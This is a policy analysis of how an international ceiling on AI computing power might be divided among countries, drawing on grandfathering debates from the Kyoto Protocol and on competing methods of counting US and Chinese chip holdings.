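# Sharing out a limit on AI computing power: grandfathering and the equity rules of climate agreements

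## Why a limit on national computing power needs a sharing rule

Computing power, or compute, is the processing power of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside a system until it fits its data. Using the finished system, for example to answer questions or write software, is called inference. The largest training runs need thousands of chips. In recent years researchers and campaigners have proposed international limits on compute because they think some future AI systems would be too dangerous to build. Most of these proposals limit the size of any one training run. If states instead agreed on a compute ceiling, meaning an upper limit on the total AI compute that a country or the world may hold or use, they would also have to agree on how much each country gets.

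Governments have argued since the early 1990s over how to share out limits on greenhouse gas emissions, with rules based on past emissions, population, economic output, and each country's responsibility and means. No government appears to have proposed a formula for dividing compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places even the general international proposals at a "conceptual or early negotiation stage". The climate record is therefore the nearest available evidence on how sharing rules work, and any conclusions about compute shares have to be drawn from it by analogy and arithmetic.

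### How people count compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The total FLOP in a training run measures how much calculation went into a model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or data centre can calculate. Limits on training runs use total FLOP. Limits on chip holdings have to use FLOP/s, because an unused chip has a speed but has not yet done any calculations.

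Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty, sets the unit at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents, whoever made it.

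FLOP counts leave out the fast memory and fast connections that chips also need. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that a system with plenty of raw speed can still be held back by slow memory. They prefer plain FLOP counts anyway, because finer measures are too complex and variable to serve as a trigger. That seems a reasonable trade for a limit on a single run. The omission would matter more under national allowances, because a country whose chips had weak memory would use up its allowance on speed it could not fully exploit.

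### Why anyone would limit it

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is the easiest of these for governments to control. Large data centres draw so much power that outsiders can detect them. It is much easier to keep people away from a physical chip than from a file or an idea. A chip's speed is easy to measure and report, and a handful of companies dominate the main steps in making advanced chips.

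Scher and colleagues offer a second argument. They would rather limit AI systems by what they can do, but they hold that nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it, so they use the amount of computation as a proxy. Al Ramiah and colleagues also favor limiting computation, because they argue that tests of a finished model cannot account for risks that the testers have not thought of.

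The amount of computation used in training becomes a less reliable proxy for an AI system's ability as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP three years from now would match one of about $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ today. Scher and colleagues propose restricting some AI research as well, while Al Ramiah and colleagues would convene experts to lower the limit regularly. A ceiling on total holdings of computing power has the same problem. If it has to keep falling, the parties will argue over shares again at every cut unless they have agreed on a formula in advance.

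### A threshold for each run, or a ceiling for each country

A per-run threshold limits the computation that may go into any one AI model. It resembles an exhaust standard, which every car has to meet without anyone deciding how many cars each country may have. In the MIRI draft, Article IV obliges each party to ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and to report runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP before they start. These thresholds are the same for the United States, China and any small state that joins.

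A uniform limit affects some states more than others. States whose companies train frontier models would have to stop work they are doing now, while most others would lose only the option to do it. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. But a uniform limit simplifies negotiation, because no party has to bargain over its own figure.

A per-run threshold does not limit a country's total stock of chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about two years to perform $10^{24}$ FLOP. On the same assumptions, a country with a million H100-equivalents would need about 17 minutes. If only run size were limited, that country could carry out tens of thousands of permitted runs a year, or use the chips to operate a very large number of copies of models it already had.

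If the only danger is in training a more capable model, a per-run threshold with good monitoring covers it, and the size of a country's stock of chips doesn't matter. Two considerations favour a ceiling on that stock. The first is inference. Scher and colleagues accept that once somebody has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments would have to control running as well as training. The second is breakout, where a state quits the agreement and races ahead before the others can react. A state with more chips when it leaves needs less time to do this. Scher and colleagues raise this objection to their own plan, and note that if the existing chips and the factories behind them were gone, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They still choose to keep the chips and monitor them, because the chips have valuable safe uses. The case for a national ceiling is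 therefore strongest for someone who doubts that monitoring will keep working or that the parties will stay in the agreement.

### What the treaty drafts contain

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the thresholds in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four focus on verification methods and leave the numbers open. The other four are a draft by Al Ramiah and colleagues, a draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The H100-equivalents in brackets are converted at 990 trillion operations per second per H100.

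| Proposal | Training run: banned above | Training run: licensed or monitored above | Speed: banned above | Speed: licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ FLOP | none | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ FLOP ($10^{23}$ for further training of existing models) | $10^{22}$ FLOP | none | 16 H100-equivalents |
| *A Narrow Path* | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{19}$ FLOP/s (about 10,100) | $10^{17}$ FLOP/s (about 101) |
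| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{20}$ FLOP/s (about 101,000) | $10^{18}$ FLOP/s (about 1,010) |

The strictest ban on training sets a compute threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest. MIRI gives three reasons for its low threshold in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*: nobody knows how much computation leads to dangerous abilities, algorithms will improve before any treaty takes effect, and current models are already strong. When Scher and colleagues were writing in 2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP.

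None of these numbers limits a country's total computing power. Even the highest speed limit, about 101,000 H100-equivalents, is the size of one very large data centre. *Keep the Future Human* defines training compute as everything that went into one neural network, including the preparation of its data, so its training limit applies to each model separately. In its political sequence, China and the United States each decide not to build superintelligence, and an international agreement follows. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes a per-run threshold, because its "cap" is a ban on developing AI systems above a set amount of computation, although the word suggests a ceiling on the total.

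Two of the drafts come close to a real ceiling but do not divide it among countries. Article VI of the MIRI draft lets its governing council, at first only the United States and China, limit the world's total annual production of AI chips so that no party can stockpile enough to shorten its breakout time. The article sets no national amounts. It does give chip sales between parties a presumption of approval, so in practice the richest and quickest buyers would take most of a limited supply, under a sharing rule that nobody had negotiated.

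Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that countries or blocs allocate production quotas to their own chipmakers under an international agreement, modelled on the oil cartel OPEC or the American quotas for controlled medicines. They name the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples, but not China. Because production quotas determine where companies make chips but do little to determine where the chips end up, they also want export controls with a quota for each buyer, in quantities that reflect "safety, geopolitical, and developmental considerations". They give no figures or formula for either kind of quota. Sastry and colleagues also give little detail. They include the redistribution of AI development across countries in a list of possible policies, and say that the co-authors differ considerably over which of those policies would be desirable.

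### The general formula

Almost every sharing rule in the climate debate has the same arithmetic behind it. Kulionis, Froemelt and Pfister (2021), in *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water*, a report for the Swiss environment office, write a country's allowance as its share multiplied by the global total. Spelled out for any measure, that becomes

$$A_i = L \times \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}$$

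Here $A_i$ is the allowance of country $i$, the amount it may hold or emit; $L$ is the total limit; $x_i$ is the country's value on the chosen measure; and the sum runs over all parties to the agreement. If $x$ is population, each country gets an equal amount per person. If $x$ is past emissions or existing chips, each party keeps its old share of the total, which climate negotiators call grandfathering.

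Under this formula, the allowances always add up to the limit. The ratio between two countries' allowances equals the ratio of their values on the measure $x$, whatever the total and whoever else has joined, so two rivals who care only about their position relative to each other can ignore the other parties. Each new party does reduce the absolute allowances of all the rest, because it increases the denominator. The formula does not help in choosing $x$. Kulionis and colleagues call the step from a global limit to national shares highly normative and explicitly decline to judge which principle is best founded.

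### Twenty million chips, divided two ways

To compare the rules, this report uses a hypothetical ceiling of 20 million H100-equivalents, a round number of the same order of magnitude as the world's present stock. Nobody has proposed this figure. The ceiling could apply to every state, or only to the United States and China, which would divide all 20 million between them while other states faced no limit.

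The table gives the two countries' population and gross domestic product (GDP), with the totals used in the bottom of the formula. The population figures are United Nations projections for 2025 from *World Population Prospects 2024*, and the GDP figures are International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025 from the April 2025 *World Economic Outlook*. Purchasing power parity corrects for a dollar buying more in some countries than in others. The American figure is the same in both GDP rows because the correction uses American prices as its baseline.

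| Measure (2025) | United States | China | The two together | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 347 | 1,416 | 1,763 | 8,232 |
| GDP at market prices (trillion dollars) | 30.51 | 19.23 | 49.74 | 113.80 |
| GDP at purchasing power parity (trillion international dollars) | 30.51 | 40.72 | 71.23 | 206.88 |

If a worldwide limit of 20 million H100-equivalents were shared out by GDP at market prices, the United States would receive 20 million × 30.51 ÷ 113.80, or about 5.4 million. China would receive about 3.4 million and the rest of the world 11.3 million. If the United States and China were the only parties, their allowances would rise to about 12.3 million and 7.7 million. The ratio between them would still be roughly 1.6 to 1, but each allowance would be 2.3 times as large. The same change would multiply both allowances by 2.9 if the limit were shared by GDP at purchasing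 power parity, and by 4.7 if it were shared by population. Negotiators would therefore have to set a much lower total for a two-party limit to restrict the two countries as much as a worldwide one.

A sharing rule also has to settle the status of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Both statistical sources list it separately from China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for nuclear facilities. That would settle monitoring, but not whose total its chips count against. A formula based on output would also have to name both the year and the edition of the IMF's estimates, because the IMF revises them every spring and autumn.

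### The three climate treaties

Climate negotiators have worked with these same variables under three main agreements. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in 1992, commits its parties to stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a safe level but gives no country a binding numerical limit. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding limits for industrialised countries only, and most of these limits are percentages of what each country emitted in 1990. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, the parties share a goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C, and if possible to 1.5°C. Each government writes its own pledge towards that goal, and the agreement sets no binding national amounts.

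## Grandfathering in climate agreements: how past emissions became entitlements

### From a base year to an assigned amount

The Kyoto Protocol turned past emissions into allowances with a short calculation. Under Article 3 of the *Kyoto Protocol* (1997), the starting point is the quantity of greenhouse gases that a country emitted in 1990. Annex B, a list at the end of the treaty, gives a percentage for each industrialised country. The allowance is that percentage of the 1990 figure, multiplied by five because the limits covered the five years from 2008 to 2012:

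$$A_i = 5 \times p_i \times E_i$$

Here $E_i$ is the country's emissions in the base year and $p_i$ is its percentage in Annex B. The treaty calls the result, $A_i$, the assigned amount. *Targets for the first commitment period*, a summary by the secretariat of the 1992 framework convention (UNFCCC), defines it as the most that a country may emit over the whole period. The calculation covers six gases, each converted into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect, much as analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents. Because the limit applied to a five-year total, a country could emit more in a cold year and less in a mild one.

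The Kyoto Protocol set the United States' limit at 93 per cent of its 1990 emissions. Müller (2005), in *Kyoto's Grandfathering Principle as an Obstacle to be Overcome*, puts American carbon dioxide emissions from burning fuel at 4.852 billion tonnes in 1990. The official calculation would add other gases and sources, but for fuel alone the limit would be 4.51 billion tonnes a year, or 22.6 billion over five years. By 2002 Americans were emitting 5.705 billion tonnes a year from fuel, or 28.5 billion over five years, so the country would have had to cut its emissions by about a fifth from their 2002 level to comply. It never ratified the treaty, so the limit was never binding.

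The percentages in Annex B range only from 92 to 110, but emissions per person varied far more between countries. The next table uses Müller's figures for carbon dioxide from fuel. Its last column shows the annual emissions per person that each country's percentage would allow, based on its 1990 population.

| | Emissions per person, 1990 (tonnes) | Annex B percentage | Yearly allowance per person (tonnes) |
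|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19.37 | 93 | 18.0 |
| Russia | 13.64 | 100 | 13.6 |
| European Union (15 members) | 8.51 | 92 | 7.8 |
| China | 1.99 | none | no limit |
| India | 0.70 | none | no limit |

An American's allowance would have been 2.3 times a western European's, almost exactly the ratio between their emissions in 1990. The negotiators focused on the percentages, but emissions in the base year almost entirely determined how the allowances were shared out.

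### How countries bargained over the percentages

The European Union went to Kyoto asking industrialised countries to cut their emissions by 15 per cent, while the United States had offered only to return to 1990 levels. The European Union settled on a cut of 8 per cent, the United States on 7 per cent and Japan on 6 per cent. Russia, Ukraine and New Zealand agreed to stay at their base-year level. Norway obtained an increase of 1 per cent, Australia 8 per cent and Iceland 10 per cent.

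The fifteen EU members treated their 8 per cent cut as a joint target and divided it among themselves, which the treaty permits and negotiators called a "bubble". Germany took on a cut of 21 per cent. Müller, who is German, points out that his country could pose as a champion because of this cut, yet would still emit 23 per cent more per person than the EU average if every member met its target.

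Kyoto gave each country its own percentage, and the total was whatever the percentages added up to, whereas the general formula for sharing rules divides a fixed total. *Burden-sharing Rules for Stabilizing Greenhouse-gas Concentrations and Their Equity Implications* (Miketa and Schrattenholzer, 2004) calls rules that distribute cuts "reductive" and rules that distribute the emissions themselves "distributive". Under Kyoto's reductive rule, Iceland's extra 10 per cent did not reduce any other country's allowance. It raised the permitted total instead. A draft from the conference, held by the UNFCCC secretariat, contains a collective cut of 6 per cent, while the final text has a cut of at least 5 per cent. One would expect a weaker target when countries can grant each other concessions without giving up any of their own allowances, although the two numbers don't prove that concessions caused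 the change.

### Other base years and the land-clearing clause

A country could also get a larger allowance from the same percentage by using a higher baseline. The treaty let the former communist states of central and eastern Europe use a base year other than 1990, because their economies had already begun to shrink by then. Poland used 1988, and Hungary used the average of 1985 to 1987, when they had more industry and so higher emissions.

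Another clause helped Australia. Article 3 lets any country whose land use was a net source of emissions in 1990 add the emissions from changes in land use, chiefly clearing forest, to its baseline. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes from fuel, farming and industry in 1990 and another 25 million from clearing land, and Annex B limits it to 108 per cent of its baseline. Without the clause, it could emit 108 million tonnes a year. With the clause, its baseline is 125 million and its allowance 135 million. If clearing then falls to 10 million tonnes a year, which costs far less than rebuilding power stations, its other sources can emit 125 million tonnes, a quarter more than in 1990, although Annex B shows an increase of only 8 per cent.

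### Russia, Ukraine and the surplus

The largest departure from the intended effect came from the collapse of the Russian and Ukrainian economies after the base year, 1990. Batruch (1998), in *"Hot Air" as Precedent for Developing Countries?*, estimates that the collapse had cut the two countries' emissions by about 30 per cent. Both nevertheless accepted a target of 100 per cent of the 1990 level. For every 100 tonnes it emitted in 1990, each country would receive 500 tonnes for the five years. If its emissions stayed at 70 tonnes a year, it would need only 350 and would have 150 left over without doing anything about the climate. Batruch defines this surplus, or "hot air", as the gap between the assigned amount and what a country would have emitted with no climate policy.

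Müller's figures give a rough estimate of Russia's surplus. In 2002 Russia emitted 1.488 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fuel, and its emissions per person were 23.5 per cent lower than in 1990. Assuming a constant population, it emitted about 1.95 billion tonnes in 1990, which gives an allowance of 9.7 billion over five years. Emissions at the 2002 rate would use 7.4 billion, leaving a surplus of about 2.3 billion tonnes from fuel alone. At their 2002 rate, the fifteen EU countries would have exceeded their joint limit by about 1.6 billion tonnes. Since the treaty let countries trade allowances, Russia's surplus could have covered this whole excess without either side burning less fuel.

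The governments concerned disliked the term "hot air". Batruch reports that they saw nothing unnatural in sharing a base year with the other industrialised countries and expected their economies to recover. When she wrote, nobody could know whether any surplus would remain by 2008. That is a fair defence of the target as a forecast, but the recovery was slow. In 2002, fuel emissions per person across all the transition economies were still 28.7 per cent below their 1990 level.

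Batruch was more worried about precedent. The parties had given the transition economies lenient terms partly because they were economically weaker, and developing countries, which were poorer still, could one day ask for a surplus on the same grounds. She thought that would seriously compromise the convention's aim of stabilising greenhouse gases.

### Knight's argument from the cost of change

Some writers defend grandfathering as fair by appealing to sovereignty, in the sense that all nations have an equal right to pollute. Miketa and Schrattenholzer doubt that this is enough. They argue that equal sovereignty justifies unequal allowances only if past usage and custom make a country's emissions legitimate, which is the point in dispute.

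In *What is grandfathering?*, Knight (2012) distinguishes versions of grandfathering that its critics tend to run together. On the strong version, only past emissions determine a country's allowance. On the weak version, past emissions only break ties. Knight, a political theorist at the University of Glasgow, defends a moderate version, in which past emissions always count in favour of a larger allowance but other considerations can outweigh them. He thinks this is the version used in practice. The Kyoto Protocol set different percentage targets for different rich countries and no limits for poor ones. The EU's emissions trading scheme for companies required member states to give away at least 95 per cent of permits from 2005 to 2007 and at least 90 per cent from 2008 to 2012, and they could auction the rest.

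Knight rejects one argument for grandfathering, that each tonne of cuts hurts a high emitter more than a low one. The claim is probably false, because high emitters usually have more cheap ways left to cut emissions. Even if it were true, it would justify giving high emitters a larger share than grandfathering does. Suppose two countries emit 6 and 3 tonnes and must cut their total to 6. Cutting in proportion leaves them with 4 and 2. But if every lost tonne hurt the high emitter more, the low emitter ought to make most of the cuts, and the high emitter would end up with a larger share of the total than before.

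He therefore asks how much good each tonne does when nobody yet has an allowance. Suppose the same two countries, equally well off, share 5 tonnes, and each first gets 2. If the low emitter gets the fifth tonne, the high emitter has to cut its emissions from 6 tonnes to 2, a cut of two thirds. If the high emitter gets it, the low emitter has to cut from 3 to 2, a cut of one third. The fifth tonne probably does more good to the high emitter, because its people have built their homes, jobs and transport around burning more fuel. They have to cut more to reach any given low level, even if each tonne is easier to cut.

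Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, applies this reasoning to several theories of justice. Utilitarians want the most total welfare, egalitarians want people to be equally well off, and prioritarians care most about the worst off. Knight argues that all of them should give somewhat more to a high emitter than to an equally rich low emitter. He thinks past emissions also matter when a rich country shares with a poor one, although the poor country should get more. If a poor country and a rich high emitter had to share 10 tonnes, the poor country might deserve 6. If the rich country had always been a low emitter, the poor country might deserve 7.

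His real-world example is Australia and Germany, which he treats as about equally rich, with emissions of roughly 18 and 9 tonnes per person. A limit of 6 tonnes for everyone would mean a cut of 67 per cent for Australians and 33 per cent for Germans. He suggests 8 tonnes for Australia and 4 for Germany instead, and describes these as cuts of 56 and 44 per cent. The 44 is a slip, because a fall from 9 tonnes to 4 is also a cut of 56 per cent. His proposal therefore leaves the ratio between the two countries unchanged, which is the strong version of grandfathering rather than the moderate one. Allowances of 7 and 5 tonnes would fit his argument better. The slip also shows how little a negotiator can learn from the argument about the size of the bonus, since any allowance above 6 tonnes for Australia would satisfy it.

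### Objections about poverty, lock-in and blame

The philosopher Simon Caney and others object that grandfathering rewards rich polluters and keeps poor countries from meeting basic needs. Knight accepts this as decisive against the strong version. In his scheme, poor countries first get what they need to develop, and past emissions then matter mainly among rich countries. This answers the objection but makes the principle much narrower. It can help set the shares of Australia and Germany, but it is almost no help with those of the United States and India, where the political fight has been.

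Another worry is that extra allowances keep high emitters dependent on fossil fuels when the aim is to end that dependence. Knight replies that someone still has to bear the cuts needed to reach a low-carbon economy. His argument is therefore strongest for a transition period. The costs of change come from equipment and habits, which wear out, so a country that still cited those costs after thirty years would have chosen to keep them.

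Axel Gosseries, who writes about grandfathering from a similar egalitarian starting point, objects that people cannot claim compensation for losing a privilege they should have known was illegitimate. He applies this to greenhouse gases after 1995. He says it would be absurd for men to claim compensation from women when workplace discrimination ends. Knight agrees about that case, but adds that some men lose more than others, and that those who lose less could owe the others something. He also doubts that ordinary people in a high-emitting society are to blame for its power stations and roads. That reply works for a commuter who has no bus to take, but it is much weaker for the governments that negotiate allowances, because they knew about the problem and made the decisions.

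### Bovens's argument from Locke

Knight treats allowances as a way to ease a transition. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, makes the stronger claim that past use can create something like a right. This was an unusual position among philosophers, and Caney wrote that "no moral and political philosopher (to my knowledge) defends grandfathering".

The argument starts with John Locke's seventeenth-century account of property in land. People may fence off and farm part of an unused common, provided they leave "enough and as good" for others and waste nothing. Some take large plots, some take small ones, and others prefer to work for wages. When there is no longer enough land for everyone, the fencing stops, and those who already have farms keep them. Bovens thinks many people find this at least partly persuasive. He then applies it to the atmosphere's capacity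 to absorb greenhouse gases. Early industry used some of that capacity and, he supposes, harmed nobody. Once it began to run short, he argues, the world should have closed the common and let existing users continue at the same levels, with any change coming through trade.

One difference is that a factory owner does not improve any particular part of the sky the way a farmer improves a field. Bovens answers with the example of fishing in a lake. Nobody can fence off fish, so the sensible way to recognise what fishermen have invested is to give each of them a quota based on past catches. When stocks collapse, the European Union takes account of how much each national economy depends on fishing, rather than setting equal quotas per inhabitant.

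Bovens acknowledges that his argument has a problem with dates. Emissions can create claims only if they were made while there was still enough and as good for others. He does not know when that period ended, but he is sure it was before anybody discovered the danger, and he guesses that today's inequalities had roughly taken shape by the time it ended. Kyoto's base year was 1990, only two years before governments signed a climate convention. A Lockean baseline would have to be earlier, and it would leave out the emissions that countries added once the atmosphere was too full. So even if Bovens is right, his argument does not support the baseline that the negotiators chose.

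Bovens also thinks the argument needs a limit. If Americans had emitted 100 times as much per person as Indians when the common closed, he says, fixing that ratio for ever would border on "moral madness". He draws the limit from a case by Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, in which several people own wells in a desert and all the wells but one run dry through no fault of their owners. Nozick holds that the owner of the remaining well may not charge whatever he likes. Bovens infers that ownership has to keep meeting Locke's conditions to some degree and can lapse when it seriously violates them. He argues that a newcomer who misses out on one of a lake's fixed number of boat licences can take up another hobby, whereas a country that misses out under fixed emission quotas stays poor in every part of life. He concludes that the world should start from existing shares and move away from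 them quickly.

Knight doubts even the starting point. A right to take from the common is attractive because everybody has it, but people born after the common closed never had it. They inherit whatever their country happened to claim, and did nothing to earn it. Knight's objection seems right for the people of poor countries although, as Bovens would presumably reply, it counts just as much against inherited land.

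### The dispute in fair-share studies

Researchers who calculate each country's fair share of the effort under the Paris Agreement have the same disagreement. In *Equitable Mitigation to Achieve the Paris Agreement Goals*, Robiou du Pont, Jeffery and colleagues (2017) calculated national shares under five rules. One of them kept each country's share of world emissions constant, which is grandfathering under another name. Kartha, Athanasiou and colleagues (2018) replied in *Cascading Biases against Poorer Countries* that grandfathering is not a principle of equity, and that counting it as one option among several makes rich countries' pledges look fairer than they are.

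In *National 'Fair Shares' in Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions within the Principled Framework of International Environmental Law*, Rajamani, Jeffery and colleagues (2021) asked which ways of sharing the effort have support in established legal principles, and they excluded grandfathering. The framework convention gives them good grounds, because Article 3 refers to equity, responsibilities and capabilities but not to any entitlement from past use. Their conclusion concerns what a country can claim as its fair share when no number has been agreed. States can still consent to a treaty with grandfathered numbers, as they did at Kyoto.

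Grandfathering can also enter through the starting point of a calculation. Many studies start each country at its present emissions and move it gradually towards a target such as equal emissions per person. Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effect of Discontinuous Fair-share Emissions Allocations Immediately Based on Equity* that this rewards countries for delay, since every year of high emissions raises the point from which the next study starts. They apply the equity rule at once instead. High emitters' allowances then drop abruptly to levels those countries could hardly reach at home, so they would have to pay for cuts elsewhere. Supporters of a gradual path can reply that no government will accept such a drop, but this defends the path only on practical grounds.

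### Why negotiators keep using it

Negotiators have reasons to use grandfathering that do not depend on these philosophical arguments. In Müller's account of Kyoto, the 1992 convention had put the first duty to act on the industrialised countries, so only they would accept binding limits, and they chose the rule. China and India argued for allowances per person during the talks, but they had no limits of their own to bargain with.

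For the countries that accepted limits, grandfathering made those limits easier to defend at home, because no industry faced a sudden loss of its existing position. It also made their records look better, since a 7 per cent cut sounds more impressive than an allowance of 18 tonnes per person compared with China's 2. Because the western countries would all face similar and fairly small tasks, none of them expected to lose heavily once allowances could be traded.

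Some theorists turn these facts into a moral argument, which Knight calls the realist justification. If high emitters will sign only a treaty that respects their position, and any treaty is better than none, the others ought to accept it. Knight compares this to protection money, which it may be right to pay, though that doesn't make the demand legitimate. Bovens uses the same comparison and adds that the reasoning hardly amounts to a moral argument. Both are right about legitimacy, but a delegation that needs a treaty this year can agree with them and still offer the high emitters their old share.

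The bargain covered only the early industrialisers, so it could not stop the growth in emissions from developing countries. Müller calculates that these countries accounted for 95 per cent of the growth in the world's fuel emissions between 1990 and 2002, some 3.1 of 3.2 billion tonnes. By 2002 the industrialised countries still committed to Kyoto produced less than a third of the world's fuel emissions, down from 41 per cent in 1990. China and India would never accept limits set as a percentage of their own 1990 emissions.

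The resistance was strong at the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, where a draft that Denmark had prepared with other rich countries leaked in the first days. It would have cut world emissions by 50 per cent and those of developed countries by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2050. Bovens recounts that developing countries calculated that people in rich countries would still be entitled to about twice as much per person as everybody else in 2050. The rich countries' cut was far deeper than anything in Annex B and would have greatly narrowed the gap. The draft still caused an outcry, partly because it would also have limited emissions from emerging economies, and partly because the remaining gap resulted from differences in emissions in the base year.

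## Applying grandfathering to compute: whose chips, counted when

Kyoto's negotiators could take their baselines from emission inventories that governments were already compiling. No public inventory of that kind exists for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that most existing chips would be identified through declarations that states make when they join a treaty. To settle what belongs in a declaration, the parties would have to agree on which country each chip belongs to, what date to count on, and whether to include smuggled, unfinished or poor-quality chips. Under a worldwide ceiling of 20 million H100-equivalents, changing only how chips are assigned to countries can move China's allowance from about 1.1 million to 2.8 million.

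### Territory, owner or user

The American company Oracle has a data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes the data centre's tenants as likely Chinese. A baseline would credit the site's chips to Indonesia if it assigned them by territory, to the United States if it assigned them by owner, and probably to China if it assigned them by user.

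Emissions accounting has a similar problem. Governments use territorial accounting, which counts the emissions released inside a country's borders. Consumption-based accounting instead assigns the emissions from making a product to the country that ends up using it. If a Chinese mill makes the steel for a German bridge, the mill's emissions belong to China on the territorial method and to Germany on the consumption method. Because China exports so many goods, its emissions look lower on the consumption method. Counting compute by user has the opposite effect and makes China's holdings look larger, because its companies rent computing power from abroad.

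A higher compute count in the baseline year gives a country a larger allowance, but in later years it uses up more of that allowance. Each government would therefore want to count generously in the baseline year and narrowly afterwards, so a treaty would need to set one counting method for all years.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rented about a fifth of their compute from abroad in November 2026. In clusters big enough to train the most advanced models, the share was about a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Around 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. A territorial baseline would give Malaysia an allowance for these chips, which it could keep if the tenants left.

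Chinese companies have also tried to own chips abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for American licences to put 1.12 million H200s, a close relative of the H100, into their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The American export-control office returned the applications without acting on them. If it had approved them, a count by owner would have given China roughly twice its end-of-2025 total, while a count by territory would have credited none of these chips to China.

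The Gulf raises the same issue for American companies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, compares ten countries as sites for data centres. It estimates that projects in the United Arab Emirates take about 22 months from approval to running chips, against 24 in the United States, but it leaves out possible delays from the war in Iran. If a territorial ceiling bound only the United States and China, an American company could build in the Emirates, and a Chinese one in Johor, without using any of its home country's allowance. Climate economists call it leakage when activity moves to a country without a limit and the total does not fall.

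Counting by user would close that gap, and the United States already has a similar rule. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule identifies a company by its ultimate parent and treats data centres that refuse to answer questions about their customers as possible violators. ChinaTalk still expects some capacity to slip through intermediaries, and worries about an exemption for systems that recommend content. The American government can also put pressure on data centre operators because it can cut off their chips. An international inspectorate would have no comparable power unless the parties granted it.

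Ownership is easier to establish, though not always clear. Because outside investors partly own some data centres, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, assigns chips to the company that controls them without applying a strict legal test. When an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts them as the cloud company's. This hardly affects the national total when Anthropic rents from Amazon, as both are American, but it matters a great deal in Johor, Malaysia, where the cloud company and its customer may come from different countries.

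### Why published estimates disagree

A Carnegie paper estimates that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025. It counts by territory and includes only large groups of connected chips. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, uses similar data for early 2025 and puts 74.4 per cent in the United States and 11.5 per cent in other countries outside China, which leaves about 14 per cent for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that the Chinese cluster data include only systems that researchers could verify, so China's true figure may be higher.

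*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts chips by number. It projected 14.3 million for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025. The Chinese figure includes 1.9 million H20s and B20s, slower chips that Nvidia designed to comply with export rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's actual H20 imports, worth almost $18 billion, at only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The H20 is much weaker than the H100, and some of the projected deliveries probably never happened because the American government restricted H20 sales in April 2025.

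Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) measures computing power by owner, using chipmakers' sales and estimates of who bought the chips. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. Google alone held about 25 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a newer count by territory, based on customs records and Chinese production. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that analysts can follow the trade because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. China's share by territory is about 10 per cent, nearly twice its share by owner. The two counts cover different periods, and customs records may also pick up chips that sales records assign to a buyer elsewhere. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6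 billion of exports to China.

| Source | Period | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | May 2025 | Advanced clusters, by territory | almost 75% | not stated |
| CSIS | End of 2025 (projected) | Number of chips | 14.3 million | 4.6 million |
| Epoch AI, owners | End of 2025 | Computing power, by owner | about 78% | just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, customs | 2022 to mid-2026 | Computing power, by territory | 72% | about 10% |

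### The grandfathered allowances

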